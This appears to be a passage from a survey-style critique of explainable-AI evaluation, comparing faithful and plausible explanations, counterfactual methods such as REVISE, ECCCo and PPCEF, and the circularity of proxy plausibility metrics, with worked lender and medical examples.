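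Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people attribute intentions to a model when they read its explanation. Someone who sees highlighted words may assume that the model summarized the text before deciding, or that it collected evidence for a decision it had already made. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned when it accurately describes the causes of a decision and the model's behaviour matches what readers assume about it. To achieve this, they propose a different order of steps. The model decides from the full text, a selector then picks out some words, and the system verifies that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. The highlights can then serve as evidence for the decision, although they may not be all the evidence that the model used.

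This ties faithfulness to people to some extent, because what an explanation means depends on how they read it. But whether that meaning is true of the model doesn't depend on whether they find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly reject plausibility as the remedy. They argue that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, while a system built to be convincing is designed to persuade that person that the decision was right. They therefore consider pursuing plausibility an ethical problem, especially when the model is wrong.

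A third objection is that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, so their ratings can reflect only plausibility. This is a reason not to use such ratings as evidence of faithfulness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same point about scores that compare explanations with what people already know. That knowledge is independent of the model, so a high score gives no information about how the model works. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that low ratings also don't show whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

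The objection doesn't show that faithfulness is impossible to test. The hint experiments compare a model's outputs on two inputs, without relying on anyone's opinion of the explanation. In other tests, researchers build a model with a known mechanism and check whether an explanation method finds it.

### The case against plausibility as a criterion

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, by Jin, Li and Hamarneh, makes the measurement argument more formally. In their causal diagram, the model and the explanation method together produce the explanation. A plausibility score measures how well the explanation matches what people consider important, and a faithfulness score, which they call truthfulness, measures how well it matches the model. The two scores have only the explanation in common, so they are conditionally independent once it is fixed. Jin and colleagues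 use truthfulness as a synonym for transparency here, and conclude that plausibility cannot indicate how transparent a model is.

Conditional independence is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the second lender's model refuses 90 people because of their income and debt, and 10 because of their postcode. Also suppose an explanation method names the real cause 80% of the time and the other cause the rest of the time.

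| Cause named in the explanation | Times named | Times correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 74 | 72 | 97% |
| Postcode | 26 | 8 | 31% |

Plausibility and faithfulness are correlated across the lender's letters because the convincing explanation is correct far more often. But the 74 letters that name income and debt all read the same, so nobody can identify the two false ones by rating how convincing they are. If the lender switched to a model that used postcodes more often, the correlation would weaken, and nobody could tell from the applicants' ratings.

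The independence also requires that nothing else links the model to people's expectations. That may be false when the model learned from labels that people supplied. A diagnostic model trained on doctors' verdicts might have picked up some of the doctors' reasons, and their expectations would then be some evidence about the model. Relying on this would be risky, because people often want an explanation in order to find out whether the model has learned something they did not expect.

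Jin and colleagues also worry about plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which they call misleading explanations. They reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each classified the tumours in 25 brain scans as high-grade or low-grade. The surgeons gave a first judgement, saw a model's prediction with a heatmap, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their own clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 (standard deviation 2.82) for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 (standard deviation 2.56) for the 95 that disagreed.

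Jin and colleagues interpret this as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a prediction. They still found an effect after adjusting for how easy each scan was. However, a surgeon who had already reached the same verdict as the model might rate the heatmap higher for that reason, and the adjustment does not rule this out. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not record whether surgeons accepted the model's suggestion or agreed with it independently.

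In a second analysis, Jin and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods on models that grade brain tumours with about 89% accuracy. They measured plausibility as the share of the highlighted area that fell inside the tumour region marked by people. The methods with higher average plausibility also gave more misleading explanations. Part of this result follows from the definition, because an explanation must have a high plausibility score to count as misleading. A method that makes every heatmap more plausible also makes the heatmaps of wrong predictions more plausible. The methods also differed in faithfulness. The tendency was the same among the five with similarly high faithfulness scores, but Jin and colleagues say that five were too few to test it properly.

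They also compared 12 of the methods on the brain scans and on a set of knee scans. The plausibility scores on the two tasks were only moderately correlated, and were higher on the brain scans, where the models were more accurate. A plausibility score therefore depends on the model and the task as well as on the explanation method. Training a model to produce more plausible heatmaps may improve the model without changing the method that draws them.

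Misleading explanations also limit what people and models can achieve together. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time. If the doctor accepts 70% of the model's predictions, regardless of whether they are correct, the accuracy of the pair is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87

This is an average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the better one. Jin and colleagues prove that the same limit applies whenever plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. Now suppose that explanations of correct predictions are more plausible, so the doctor accepts 80% of correct predictions and 20% of wrong ones. If the doctor's own accuracy is the same on every case, the pair is right 92.8% of the time. The proof assumes that people either accept a prediction or ignore it entirely, which Jin and colleagues admit is a simplification.

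They recommend that researchers stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimize explanation methods. They would still measure it as a step towards something more useful, such as checking whether explanations look less plausible when the prediction is wrong. In earlier work on brain tumours, they found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the prediction. If the correlation were stronger, a strange-looking heatmap would usefully warn a doctor that the prediction may be wrong.

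The argument that plausibility does not measure faithfulness seems strong to the extent that the model is independent of people's expectations. The recommendation to stop optimizing plausibility also depends on the premise that the main purpose of an explanation is to help people understand how a model reached its decision.

### The case for putting contextual plausibility first

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose that explanations for many users should put contextual plausibility ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm. By this they mean that an explanation should make sense in the user's situation and draw on knowledge of the field. They imagine a system that recommends a change in a patient's medication and explains it with SHAP values such as +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. The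 numbers may be accurate, but a nurse wants to know why the change makes clinical sense.

The complaint behind this proposal has some support. A faithful explanation has little practical value if nobody uses it, and Zhang, Lakkaraju and colleagues write in *Position* that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often discard them after generating them.

Meske and colleagues' own evidence comes from interviewing six nursing staff in Germany and observing them at work, and from interviewing six AI experts. The nursing staff wanted concrete examples, plain language and explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague. None said they wanted to understand how an algorithm works. The group is very small, and many of their requests were for help with documentation, videos or translation, which have little to do with explaining a model's decision. What people ask for may also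 differ from what would protect them. Ben, for example, has no reason to ask about postcodes if he has never thought they might matter.

The proposal makes most sense as a distinction between two tasks. An explanation describes what led the model to a decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is good. Meske and colleagues mention that Swartout drew a similar distinction for expert systems in 1983. Suppose that a model recommends a lower dose because of the patient's age, but the nurse reads that the reason is the patient's weak kidneys, which would clear the drug too slowly. That could be a medically sound justification, but it would be a false explanation of the model's output. The nurse might then trust the model with a young patient whose kidneys are failing, even though it would not lower the dose for that patient.

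Meske and colleagues are aware of this danger and separate plausibility from four other criteria: fidelity, factual truth, agreement with professional knowledge and usefulness for the decision. When an explanation accompanies a decision model, they define fidelity as requiring that the factors presented as decisive were decisive for the model's output. This definition is closer to faithfulness than to agreement between outputs. Depending on the stakes, they allow an explanation to leave out some computational steps or secondary factors, but never to assert reasons that the model's decision logic does not support.

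Like Jin and colleagues, Meske and colleagues reject plausibility as a substitute for faithfulness. The two groups differ mainly over whether plausibility is worth pursuing once an explanation is faithful. Under Meske and colleagues' rule, the lender would not be allowed to tell Ben that his income was too low for his debt, because that was not why the model refused him.

The rule is harder to apply to omissions. A lender could truthfully tell Ben that the model considers income and debt, and leave out the postcode as a minor detail. Meske and colleagues would let experts in the field and the organization using the system decide which factors an explanation must always mention, but in Ben's case that organization is the lender that kept the postcode rule secret.

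## Realistic counterfactuals that say little about the model

An explanation can be convincing but misleading even when nobody is hiding anything. Many methods that produce realistic counterfactuals rely on a second model that has learned what the data looks like. The realism may then come from the second model and have little to do with the decision being explained.

### Searching with a second model

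Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) introduced REVISE, a well-known method of this kind, in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. They were concerned that the smallest change that would get an applicant a loan might be one that few people in the applicant's circumstances could make. REVISE therefore trains a variational autoencoder on the same data as the decision model. The autoencoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, which is a point in its "latent space". Training makes most points in this space decode to something that resembles the data.

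REVISE encodes the applicant as a point z in the latent space. It then moves z in small steps, decodes each new point into an ordinary input G(z), and stops when the decision model approves. The steps aim to lower this sum:

loss(f(G(z)), y′) + λ · d(x, G(z))

These are the terms of the basic search, but REVISE can return only inputs that the decoder can produce.

Suppose that people in the lender's files who earn more also tend to owe more. The autoencoder learns this pattern, so for the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, REVISE might produce a counterfactual with an income of 40 and a debt of 15. It is valid, because its score of exactly 25 is enough to get the loan, and it describes a realistic person. But the extra debt comes from the autoencoder, and the applicant could easily conclude from it that a larger debt does no harm, when any debt lowers the score in the lender's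 model.

Joshi and colleagues present REVISE mainly as a source of advice, and advice should probably reflect how incomes and debts move together. But using a second model does not guarantee realistic counterfactuals. For a credit-card client who a neural network predicted would default, REVISE proposed a most recent bill of about 2,060 and a largest bill over the last six months of about 1,549. Joshi and colleagues point out that the two figures contradict each other, since the most recent bill is higher than the largest.

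The same problem affects images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that when a generative model produces the counterfactual, it is hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generative model learned about normal images, or an artifact of the search. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) notes that such methods often produce explanations that do not match how the classifier decides.

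### Three ways to turn a nine into a seven

The digit classifier that Altmeyer and colleagues trained was a simple neural network with an accuracy above 90%, and they did nothing to make it robust. Their three valid counterfactuals for the same nine came from different kinds of search:

- The basic search of Wachter and colleagues left the nine almost unchanged.
- A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for inputs that make the classifier confident, produced something like an adversarial example, an input with changes that fool a model but make no sense to a person.
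- REVISE produced a picture that looked much more like a real seven.

The almost unchanged nine looks little like a seven, but it shows that a barely visible change can flip the classifier's answer. Someone who saw only the picture from REVISE might conclude that the classifier had learned what sevens look like. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, warns that a narrow focus on plausibility can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems in this way.

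### Definitions based on two distributions

Altmeyer and colleagues define plausibility and faithfulness in terms of probability distributions. A counterfactual x′ is plausible if it comes from p(x | y′), the true distribution of inputs in the target class y′. It is faithful if it comes from pθ(x | y′), the distribution the model has learned for that class, where θ is the model's parameters. With handwritten digits, for example, a plausible seven looks like the sevens people write, and a faithful seven looks like what the classifier has learned to treat as a seven.

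Plausibility, under this definition, is a form of computational plausibility. The definition of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it requires consistency with what the model has learned about the data but does not cover how the model reached a particular output. An applicant with an income of 90 and no debt might be typical of what a lender's model has learned about approved applicants, yet explain very little about why the model refused someone with a score of 20.

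A classifier doesn't normally output a distribution over inputs, so researchers have to extract one. A neural network first calculates a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(f_k(x))

Here f_y(x) is the logit for class y, and the sum runs over all classes. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed that the same logits can also define a distribution over inputs. The energy is the negative logit, E(x | y) = −f_y(x), and an input's probability within a class is proportional to exp(−E(x | y)). If one picture has a logit of 8 for "seven" and another has a logit of 5, the first is exp(3), or about 20, times as probable under the model's distribution of sevens.

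To draw examples from this distribution, Altmeyer and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which starts from a random input and repeats the following step:

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) · ∇E(xⱼ | y′) + ε · rⱼ

The gradient ∇E gives the direction in which energy rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the input towards lower energy. The random noise rⱼ keeps the samples from all settling at the points of lowest energy. The formula in the 2023 paper has the energy where its gradient belongs, apparently by mistake. If the steps are small enough and there are enough of them, the samples follow the model's distribution. Altmeyer and colleagues take 500 steps per sample.

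The unfaithfulness score is the average distance from the counterfactual to these generated samples, and the implausibility score is its average distance to real training examples of the target class. Lower scores are better for both.

### The ECCCo objective

The method that Altmeyer and colleagues propose is called ECCCo, short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals. It needs no second model and searches for the input that minimizes

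loss(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′ | y′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The basic search has two terms, the loss and the distance. The method aims for faithfulness by adding an energy term, which favors inputs that are probable under the model's own distribution for the target class.

The last term, Ω, penalizes inputs for which the model's prediction is uncertain. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted label with a set of plausible labels. Researchers record the probability that the model assigns to the correct label of each of some held-out examples. For a permitted error rate of 10%, they choose a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities pass. The set for a new input contains every label whose probability passes the cutoff, so a clear seven might give {7} and an ambiguous one {7, 9}. Ω is a smooth version of the set's size, so the search can reduce it gradually.

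A variant called ECCCo+ runs the same search on a simplified description of the data, made from the directions in which the data varies most.

### Results on the housing data

California Housing, one of the eight datasets in the benchmark, contains housing records in two classes. Altmeyer and colleagues explained several models trained on this data, including an ordinary ensemble, which averages the outputs of five neural networks, and an ensemble of joint energy models. Grathwohl and colleagues designed the joint energy model to learn both to predict the class and to give real inputs lower energy than inputs it generates itself, so its energy should reflect the data.

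| Model explained | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Basic search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary ensemble | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy ensemble | Basic search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy ensemble | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy ensemble | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo has the best unfaithfulness score but by far the worst implausibility score. For the joint energy ensemble, REVISE and ECCCo have nearly the same unfaithfulness score and fairly close implausibility scores.

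The most informative comparison is probably between the two models' implausibility scores. REVISE scores 0.58 for one and 0.59 for the other, so its counterfactuals are about equally realistic whichever model it explains, and their realism doesn't show which model has learned the data better. With ECCCo, implausibility falls from 1.94 for one model to 0.69 for the other, so an unrealistic counterfactual from ECCCo may be a useful warning about the model.

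The joint energy ensemble is better in this sense but slightly less accurate, classifying 86% of the test cases correctly compared with 88% for the ordinary ensemble. A lender that chose its model by accuracy alone would pick the ordinary ensemble, whose ECCCo counterfactuals are less realistic.

The table includes only valid counterfactuals, which favours REVISE because many of its counterfactuals were invalid. Only 74% were valid for the ordinary ensemble and 62% for the joint energy ensemble, compared with 100% for ECCCo on both. REVISE and ECCCo also required larger changes than the basic search. For the ordinary ensemble, the average L1 distance from the original was 5.42 for REVISE, 4.77 for ECCCo and 1.05 for the basic search.

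Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations of the data, but their full results don't support such a strict rule. On the handwritten digits, ECCCo's implausibility was 0.46 for a joint energy model and 0.42 for an ordinary network, the opposite of what you would expect if the rule held.

### What the unfaithfulness score measures

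ECCCo lowers the energy of its counterfactual, and the unfaithfulness score measures distance to samples that also come from moving towards lower energy. This gives ECCCo a built-in advantage on the score. The advantage may be larger than the theory of Langevin dynamics suggests, because the sampler uses very little noise. A step size of 2 (ε² in the formula above) should go with noise of about 1.4, but Altmeyer and colleagues follow the common practice of setting the two separately and use noise of 0.01. The samples then tend to gather at points of low energy, and ECCCo also moves its counterfactual towards such points.

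ECCCo sometimes scores worse than other methods, so the outcome is not completely fixed. On an artificial dataset of two concentric circles, valid counterfactuals from REVISE for an ordinary network had an unfaithfulness of 0.01, compared with 0.71 for ECCCo. But this result also casts doubt on the score, because a counterfactual can be at an average distance of 0.01 from the samples only if the samples lie almost on top of one another, whereas the real data forms a ring.

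Average distance is also a poor measure of closeness to a ring. If the real examples lie on a circle with a radius of 1, the centre is at an average distance of 1 from them, while a point on the circle is at an average distance of about 1.27. The implausibility score would therefore rate a counterfactual at the centre, where there is no data, as more plausible than one on the circle.

In the appendix, Altmeyer and colleagues report a variant they abandoned, ECCCo-L1, which penalizes the unfaithfulness score directly. For the ordinary ensemble on the housing data, it scored 1.23, compared with 3.71 for standard ECCCo when invalid counterfactuals are included. Optimizing the score directly seems to explain little of this gap, because ECCCo-L1 still scored 1.24 with the penalty switched off. Standard ECCCo without its energy term scored 4.05. Without those terms the two searches should be the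 same, and their results do match on implausibility (1.16), distance (1.08) and uncertainty (0.14). The two unfaithfulness scores probably used different generated samples. If so, the choice of samples can change the score about ten times as much as the choice between ECCCo and REVISE, which differ by only 0.27.

A more basic objection is that an ordinary classifier may not have learned a distribution over inputs. Its training rewards correct class probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, and so do logits of 7 and 6. But the energy of the first class, which is its negative logit, changes from −2 to −7. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that one can add the same function of the input to every logit,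 whatever that function is, without changing any prediction. Two classifiers could therefore make the same predictions on every input but have different "learned distributions", so a counterfactual could be faithful to one and unfaithful to the other.

Faithfulness is supposed to distinguish models that have the same outputs but different internal processes. But the added function cancels out before the model produces its probabilities, so it plays no part in the decision.

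The lender's model is an even simpler case. Suppose its logit is income minus debt minus 25 for approval and 0 for refusal. The energy for approval then falls without limit as income rises, so the "most typical" approved applicant would have infinite income, and the energy doesn't define a proper distribution. Altmeyer and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. They report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots on the energy term unless they restrain it.

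These objections are weaker for joint energy models, whose training does determine how energy varies between inputs. They may also be weaker for ordinary classifiers. Srinivas and Fleuret found that gradient-based explanations improved when they trained a classifier's hidden distribution to match the data, and got worse when they trained it to diverge. They conjecture that ordinary training partly aligns the hidden distribution with the data by accident. ECCCo's scores for an ordinary classifier may therefore mean something, depending on how close that alignment is.

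### What the implausibility score misses

No participants rated the counterfactuals, so "plausible" in these results means close to the data. The digit results suggest that closeness is a poor guide to appearance, at least as the benchmark measures it for images, with a standard formula for how much two pictures differ in structure. For the ordinary network, the scores were:

| Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
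|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| Schut and colleagues | 0.247 | 0.303 |
| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 |
| Basic search | 0.247 | 0.344 |
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |

The method whose seven looked like an adversarial example is almost level with REVISE on implausibility, although only its valid counterfactuals, about 4% of the total, counted towards this score. REVISE scores slightly better than ECCCo+, but Altmeyer and colleagues thought the pictures from ECCCo+ looked much better. They add that REVISE gave better pictures with larger search steps. The unfaithfulness scores barely differ.

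### Training models to have plausible counterfactuals

If a faithful method can only be as plausible as the model allows, one remedy is to change the model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the model is still learning and use them to correct it. At each stage, they take some training examples, search for a counterfactual in another class, and pair it with a real example of that class, x⁺. They then add this term to the usual training loss:

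E(x⁺ | y′) − E(x′ | y′)

Minimizing this term lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual. If the model classifies a bizarre input as a seven, training makes that input less typical of the model's sevens, and later searches should end closer to real sevens. Another term uses unfinished counterfactuals, which the search has changed only slightly, to train the model to keep the same prediction under such small changes.

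The training can use any gradient-based search method. ECCCo generally worked best, while REVISE often brought smaller improvements and was more likely to increase implausibility. This is evidence that REVISE's counterfactuals mostly reflect its autoencoder, since such counterfactuals give the classifier little to learn from.

Compared with ordinary training, the average distance from the counterfactuals to real examples fell by 10% to 11% on three of the four real tabular datasets, including California Housing, and hardly changed on the fourth, which contains census records. It fell by 6% on the digits and 59% on the concentric circles. The headline figure of up to 90% comes from the circles, using a different measure that compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real examples. That measure was too noisy on the digits to show anything.

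These tests again measure closeness to the data, and they use ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals for the new models. Less predictably, the models also became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input. This is partly by design, because of the term for unfinished counterfactuals, but Altmeyer and colleagues still found a substantial improvement without that term, so the training seems to change more than the score it targets. Accuracy on unaltered test data stayed about the same in most cases.

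On some datasets, fewer searches found a valid counterfactual. The share fell from 99% to 68% on the census data and from 100% to 72% on a set of credit-card records. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that longer searches would find more, and that the method is meant to remove counterfactuals that require only small changes but are unrealistic. An applicant might still prefer an unrealistic counterfactual to none.

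The method can also make a model rely less on features that people cannot change. On the credit-card records, protecting age this way reduced the model's measured sensitivity to it from 0.20 to zero, but on another credit dataset the sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a model's owner could misuse this control to make decisions depend more on features that some groups find harder to change. The explanations could still be entirely faithful, because the training would have changed the model's decisions as well as its explanations.

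## Why proxy metrics for plausibility are circular

Researchers normally score plausibility without human judges, as in the experiments with ECCCo. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and reports that evaluation is heavily skewed towards proxy tasks that involve no people.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

The 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues covers 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, including 100 that each present a method. Its counts use both totals, which are easy to mix up:

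| What the papers did | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran any kind of user study | 36 of 117 papers | 31% |
| Tested their own method on users | 25 of 100 method papers | 25% |
| Compared methods in a user study | 7 of 100 method papers | 7% |
| Compared methods in any way, including by computed scores | 40 of 100 method papers | 40% |

The survey's best-known figure, that only 21% of the methods had been tested on users, seems to come from dividing the 25 papers by 117 instead of 100. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still cites the 21% and the 7% as evidence of the gap. Keane and colleagues also found that the share of papers with user studies was falling as the number of methods grew.

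The 7% figure matters most for plausibility because many user studies compare a counterfactual with no explanation. Such studies can show that counterfactuals help people, but not that one designer's idea of a plausible counterfactual is better than another's.

A newer count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), covers explanations of every kind. The researchers searched a database and found 18,254 papers, of which only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 (54%) had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of all the papers found.

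The 0.7% is best treated as a minimum, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The search terms did not include "user study", so the search would have missed papers whose abstracts used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. Surveys based on reading every paper give higher figures. Nauta and colleagues, for example, found one in five. The true share is probably closer to one in five, which would still leave most methods untested.

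Some of the 109 relevant papers without a user test argued that they didn't need one because their method was explainable by design.

### From a good score to a claim about people

Researchers without a user study usually offer a computed score instead. Keane and colleagues observe that such evaluations "often directly parallel the theoretical claim". For example, a designer might say that a method is plausible because it stays within the data distribution, and then show that its counterfactuals are in-distribution. They raise the circularity of this practice in a footnote but set the issue aside.

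For each idea of plausibility, Delaney and colleagues list the methods built on it and the metrics researchers use to assess it. These methods and metrics are often closely related. Wachter and colleagues' search minimizes L1 distance, which is also a standard score for closeness. Van Looveren and Klaise proposed both a search that lowers an autoencoder's error and IM1, a score that also uses autoencoders.

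In one recent method, the objective and the score are almost identical. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, introduced PPCEF. It first trains a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how densely the data is packed around any point. Its search then adds this penalty to the usual terms:

max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0)

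Here p(x′ | y′) is the estimated density of the target class at the counterfactual, and δ is a threshold. The penalty is zero once the density reaches the threshold. The paper's score for "probabilistic plausibility" is the share of counterfactuals whose density reaches the same threshold.

With a simple classifier, PPCEF scored 0.99 or 1.00 on all seven datasets. On a dataset of law students, the results included:

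| Method | Share reaching the density threshold | L1 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values taken from real cases | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Basic search of Wachter and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Density constraint of Artelt and Hammer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| PPCEF | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The threshold is based on the median density of the training data, so roughly half of the real students would fail the test, and PPCEF's invented students count as more plausible than real ones.

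Artelt and Hammer's method also requires the density to exceed a threshold, but it estimates density with a mixture of bell curves instead of a flow. Its counterfactuals presumably meet the threshold under its own estimate, but only 40% pass under the flow's. A perfect score seems to require optimizing the same density model used for scoring, not just sharing the same idea of plausibility. Wielopolski and colleagues also found that methods that don't aim to meet a density threshold didn't happen to meet it anyway.

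The paper justifies its focus on density by arguing that plausibility increases users' trust, since people would hardly trust an unrealistic combination of features. That may well be true, but the experiments had no participants, so they did not test it.

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) continues this practice in a comparison of 14 methods on 18 datasets. It scores plausibility as density under the type of flow that PPCEF uses. PPCEF, which two members of the team had also worked on, was among the methods with the highest density. *CEL* states that its set of metrics ensures realistic explanations, again without a user test.

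If D is the quantity that a method optimizes, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Designers suppose that people find a counterfactual plausible when D is good, for example when the distance is small or the density is high.
2. They build a method that optimizes D.
3. They measure D on the method's counterfactuals and find that it is good.
4. They conclude that people would find the counterfactuals plausible.

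The measurement shows that the method does what its designers built it to do. Concluding that its explanations are plausible requires assuming that the distance D tracks what people find plausible. The designers assumed this from the start, and the measurement doesn't test it. If people found close counterfactuals baffling, the search would still return them and the distances would still be small.

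Anyone who already accepts the bridging assumption can accept the conclusion without making a logical mistake. But the reasoning gives people who doubt the assumption no grounds for accepting the conclusion, and they are the people a plausibility score is supposed to persuade.

The assumption needs support from another source. Dembinsky and colleagues list 25 papers that score how small a counterfactual's changes are, and they state the assumption as a requirement, saying that changes should be minimal so that counterfactuals are understandable and believable. Tests on people have so far given it little support. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that computed metrics matched the ratings of 167 participants only weakly.

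### How much a high score should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the problem. Let C be the claim that people find a method's counterfactuals convincing, and let H be a high score. Then:

odds of C after the test = odds of C before × P(H | C) / P(H | not C)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the result is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

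Suppose you give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the explanations convince people, so the odds are 1. The designers have tuned the search until it reliably reaches high scores, so the probability of a high score is 0.95 whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and your probability stays at 0.5. High scores on eighteen datasets wouldn't change it either, because each would multiply the odds by 1.

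Now suppose researchers show the counterfactuals to people. If the claim is true, the study has a 0.8 probability of a favorable result. If it is false, the probability is 0.3, because participants can be polite and samples can be unrepresentative. A favorable result has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and raises your probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to about 0.73. An unfavorable result would lower it to about 0.22. The study is informative because it could have produced an unfavorable result.

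A user study can be nearly as uninformative as a computed score if its design makes success easy. Suh and colleagues found that many papers just asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with a clearly worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. If such a study has a 0.9 probability of a favorable result when the claim is true and 0.8 when it is false, a favorable result raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to only 0.53.

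### Two winners for the same applicant

Circular evaluations can support opposite conclusions. The lender's applicant from the earlier example has an income of 30 and a debt of 10. Suppose the typical approved applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 12. One team builds a method that stays close to the applicant and returns counterfactual A, while another builds one that stays close to typical data and returns counterfactual B.

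| Counterfactual | Income | Debt | L1 distance from the applicant | L1 distance from the typical approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 45 | 12 | 17 | 0 |

Both counterfactuals are valid because they reach the lender's threshold of 25. The first team reports that its counterfactual is more plausible, with a score of 5 against 17, and the second team reports the same of its own, with a score of 0 against 12. Each team measured correctly, and its counterfactual won on the score it chose. Repeating the measurements on ten thousand applicants would not resolve the disagreement.

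Adding the two distances doesn't settle the choice between A and B either, because both total 17 with equal weights. A ranks higher if closeness to the applicant gets slightly more weight, and B ranks higher if closeness to typical data does, so whoever sets the weights decides the result.

Applicants could choose between A and B, at least for themselves, but the distances don't show which they would prefer or why. They might prefer A because an extra 5 thousand sounds achievable. They might prefer B because it describes a customer the lender obviously wants, while A describes someone who only just got the loan. Or they might find B puzzling because it involves borrowing more.

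Furman and colleagues found that no counterfactual method was best on every metric. PPCEF and a method based on a variational autoencoder produced counterfactuals with high density, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, and DiCE changed the fewest features. A designer who preferred any of these methods could choose a definition of plausibility under which it did well.

### What the scores are still good for

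Successful optimization is still a real finding, and differences in success and speed matter to anyone who has to run the software. On the HELOC credit dataset, Artelt and Hammer's method returned no counterfactuals. A prototype-guided method took 9,655 seconds on the same data, while PPCEF took 12 seconds.

Proxy scores can even be evidence of plausibility if it was uncertain whether the search would succeed. Suppose a new search has a 60% chance of producing in-distribution counterfactuals, there is an independent 50% chance that people find such counterfactuals convincing, and nothing out-of-distribution would convince them. The chance that the method will convince people is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, before the test and 50% after a high score. No score can raise it further, because the remaining doubt is entirely about the bridging assumption that people find in-distribution counterfactuals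 convincing.

Researchers also score predictive models on what the models were trained to optimize, but this isn't circular in the way that proxy metrics for plausibility are. For example, a lender trains a model to make few errors about past borrowers and then judges it by its errors about other borrowers. The correct answers come from outside the model, since they record whether the borrowers repaid. The model also has to predict without seeing those answers, so it can fail on new borrowers even if it did perfectly in training.

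New applicants don't test a counterfactual search the way their repayment records test a credit model, because the search starts again and minimizes the distance for each applicant. Wielopolski and colleagues held back part of each dataset to check that the search works on new cases, but apparently the same density model guided the search and scored the result. The nearest equivalent of a repayment record would be the judgement of people who had no part in designing the method.

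A useful score can become a worse measure once researchers optimize for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports this for metrics that assess explanations made of highlighted words.

It helps to score a method on a metric that it was not built to optimize. In tests by Furman and colleagues on models that predict a number, the basic search of Wachter and colleagues reached a higher density than the only other method tested, although the search's objective has no density term. The objective did not guarantee that result, so we learn something new about the search. But the result is not evidence about what people find plausible without a bridging assumption that links density to their judgments.

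Agreement between several metrics can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Density, the local outlier factor and autoencoder error all measure nearness to the data in some way, so a method that does well on all three hasn't passed three independent tests. Some methods also optimize these metrics. For example, Wielopolski and colleagues describe DACE, which includes the local outlier factor in its objective.

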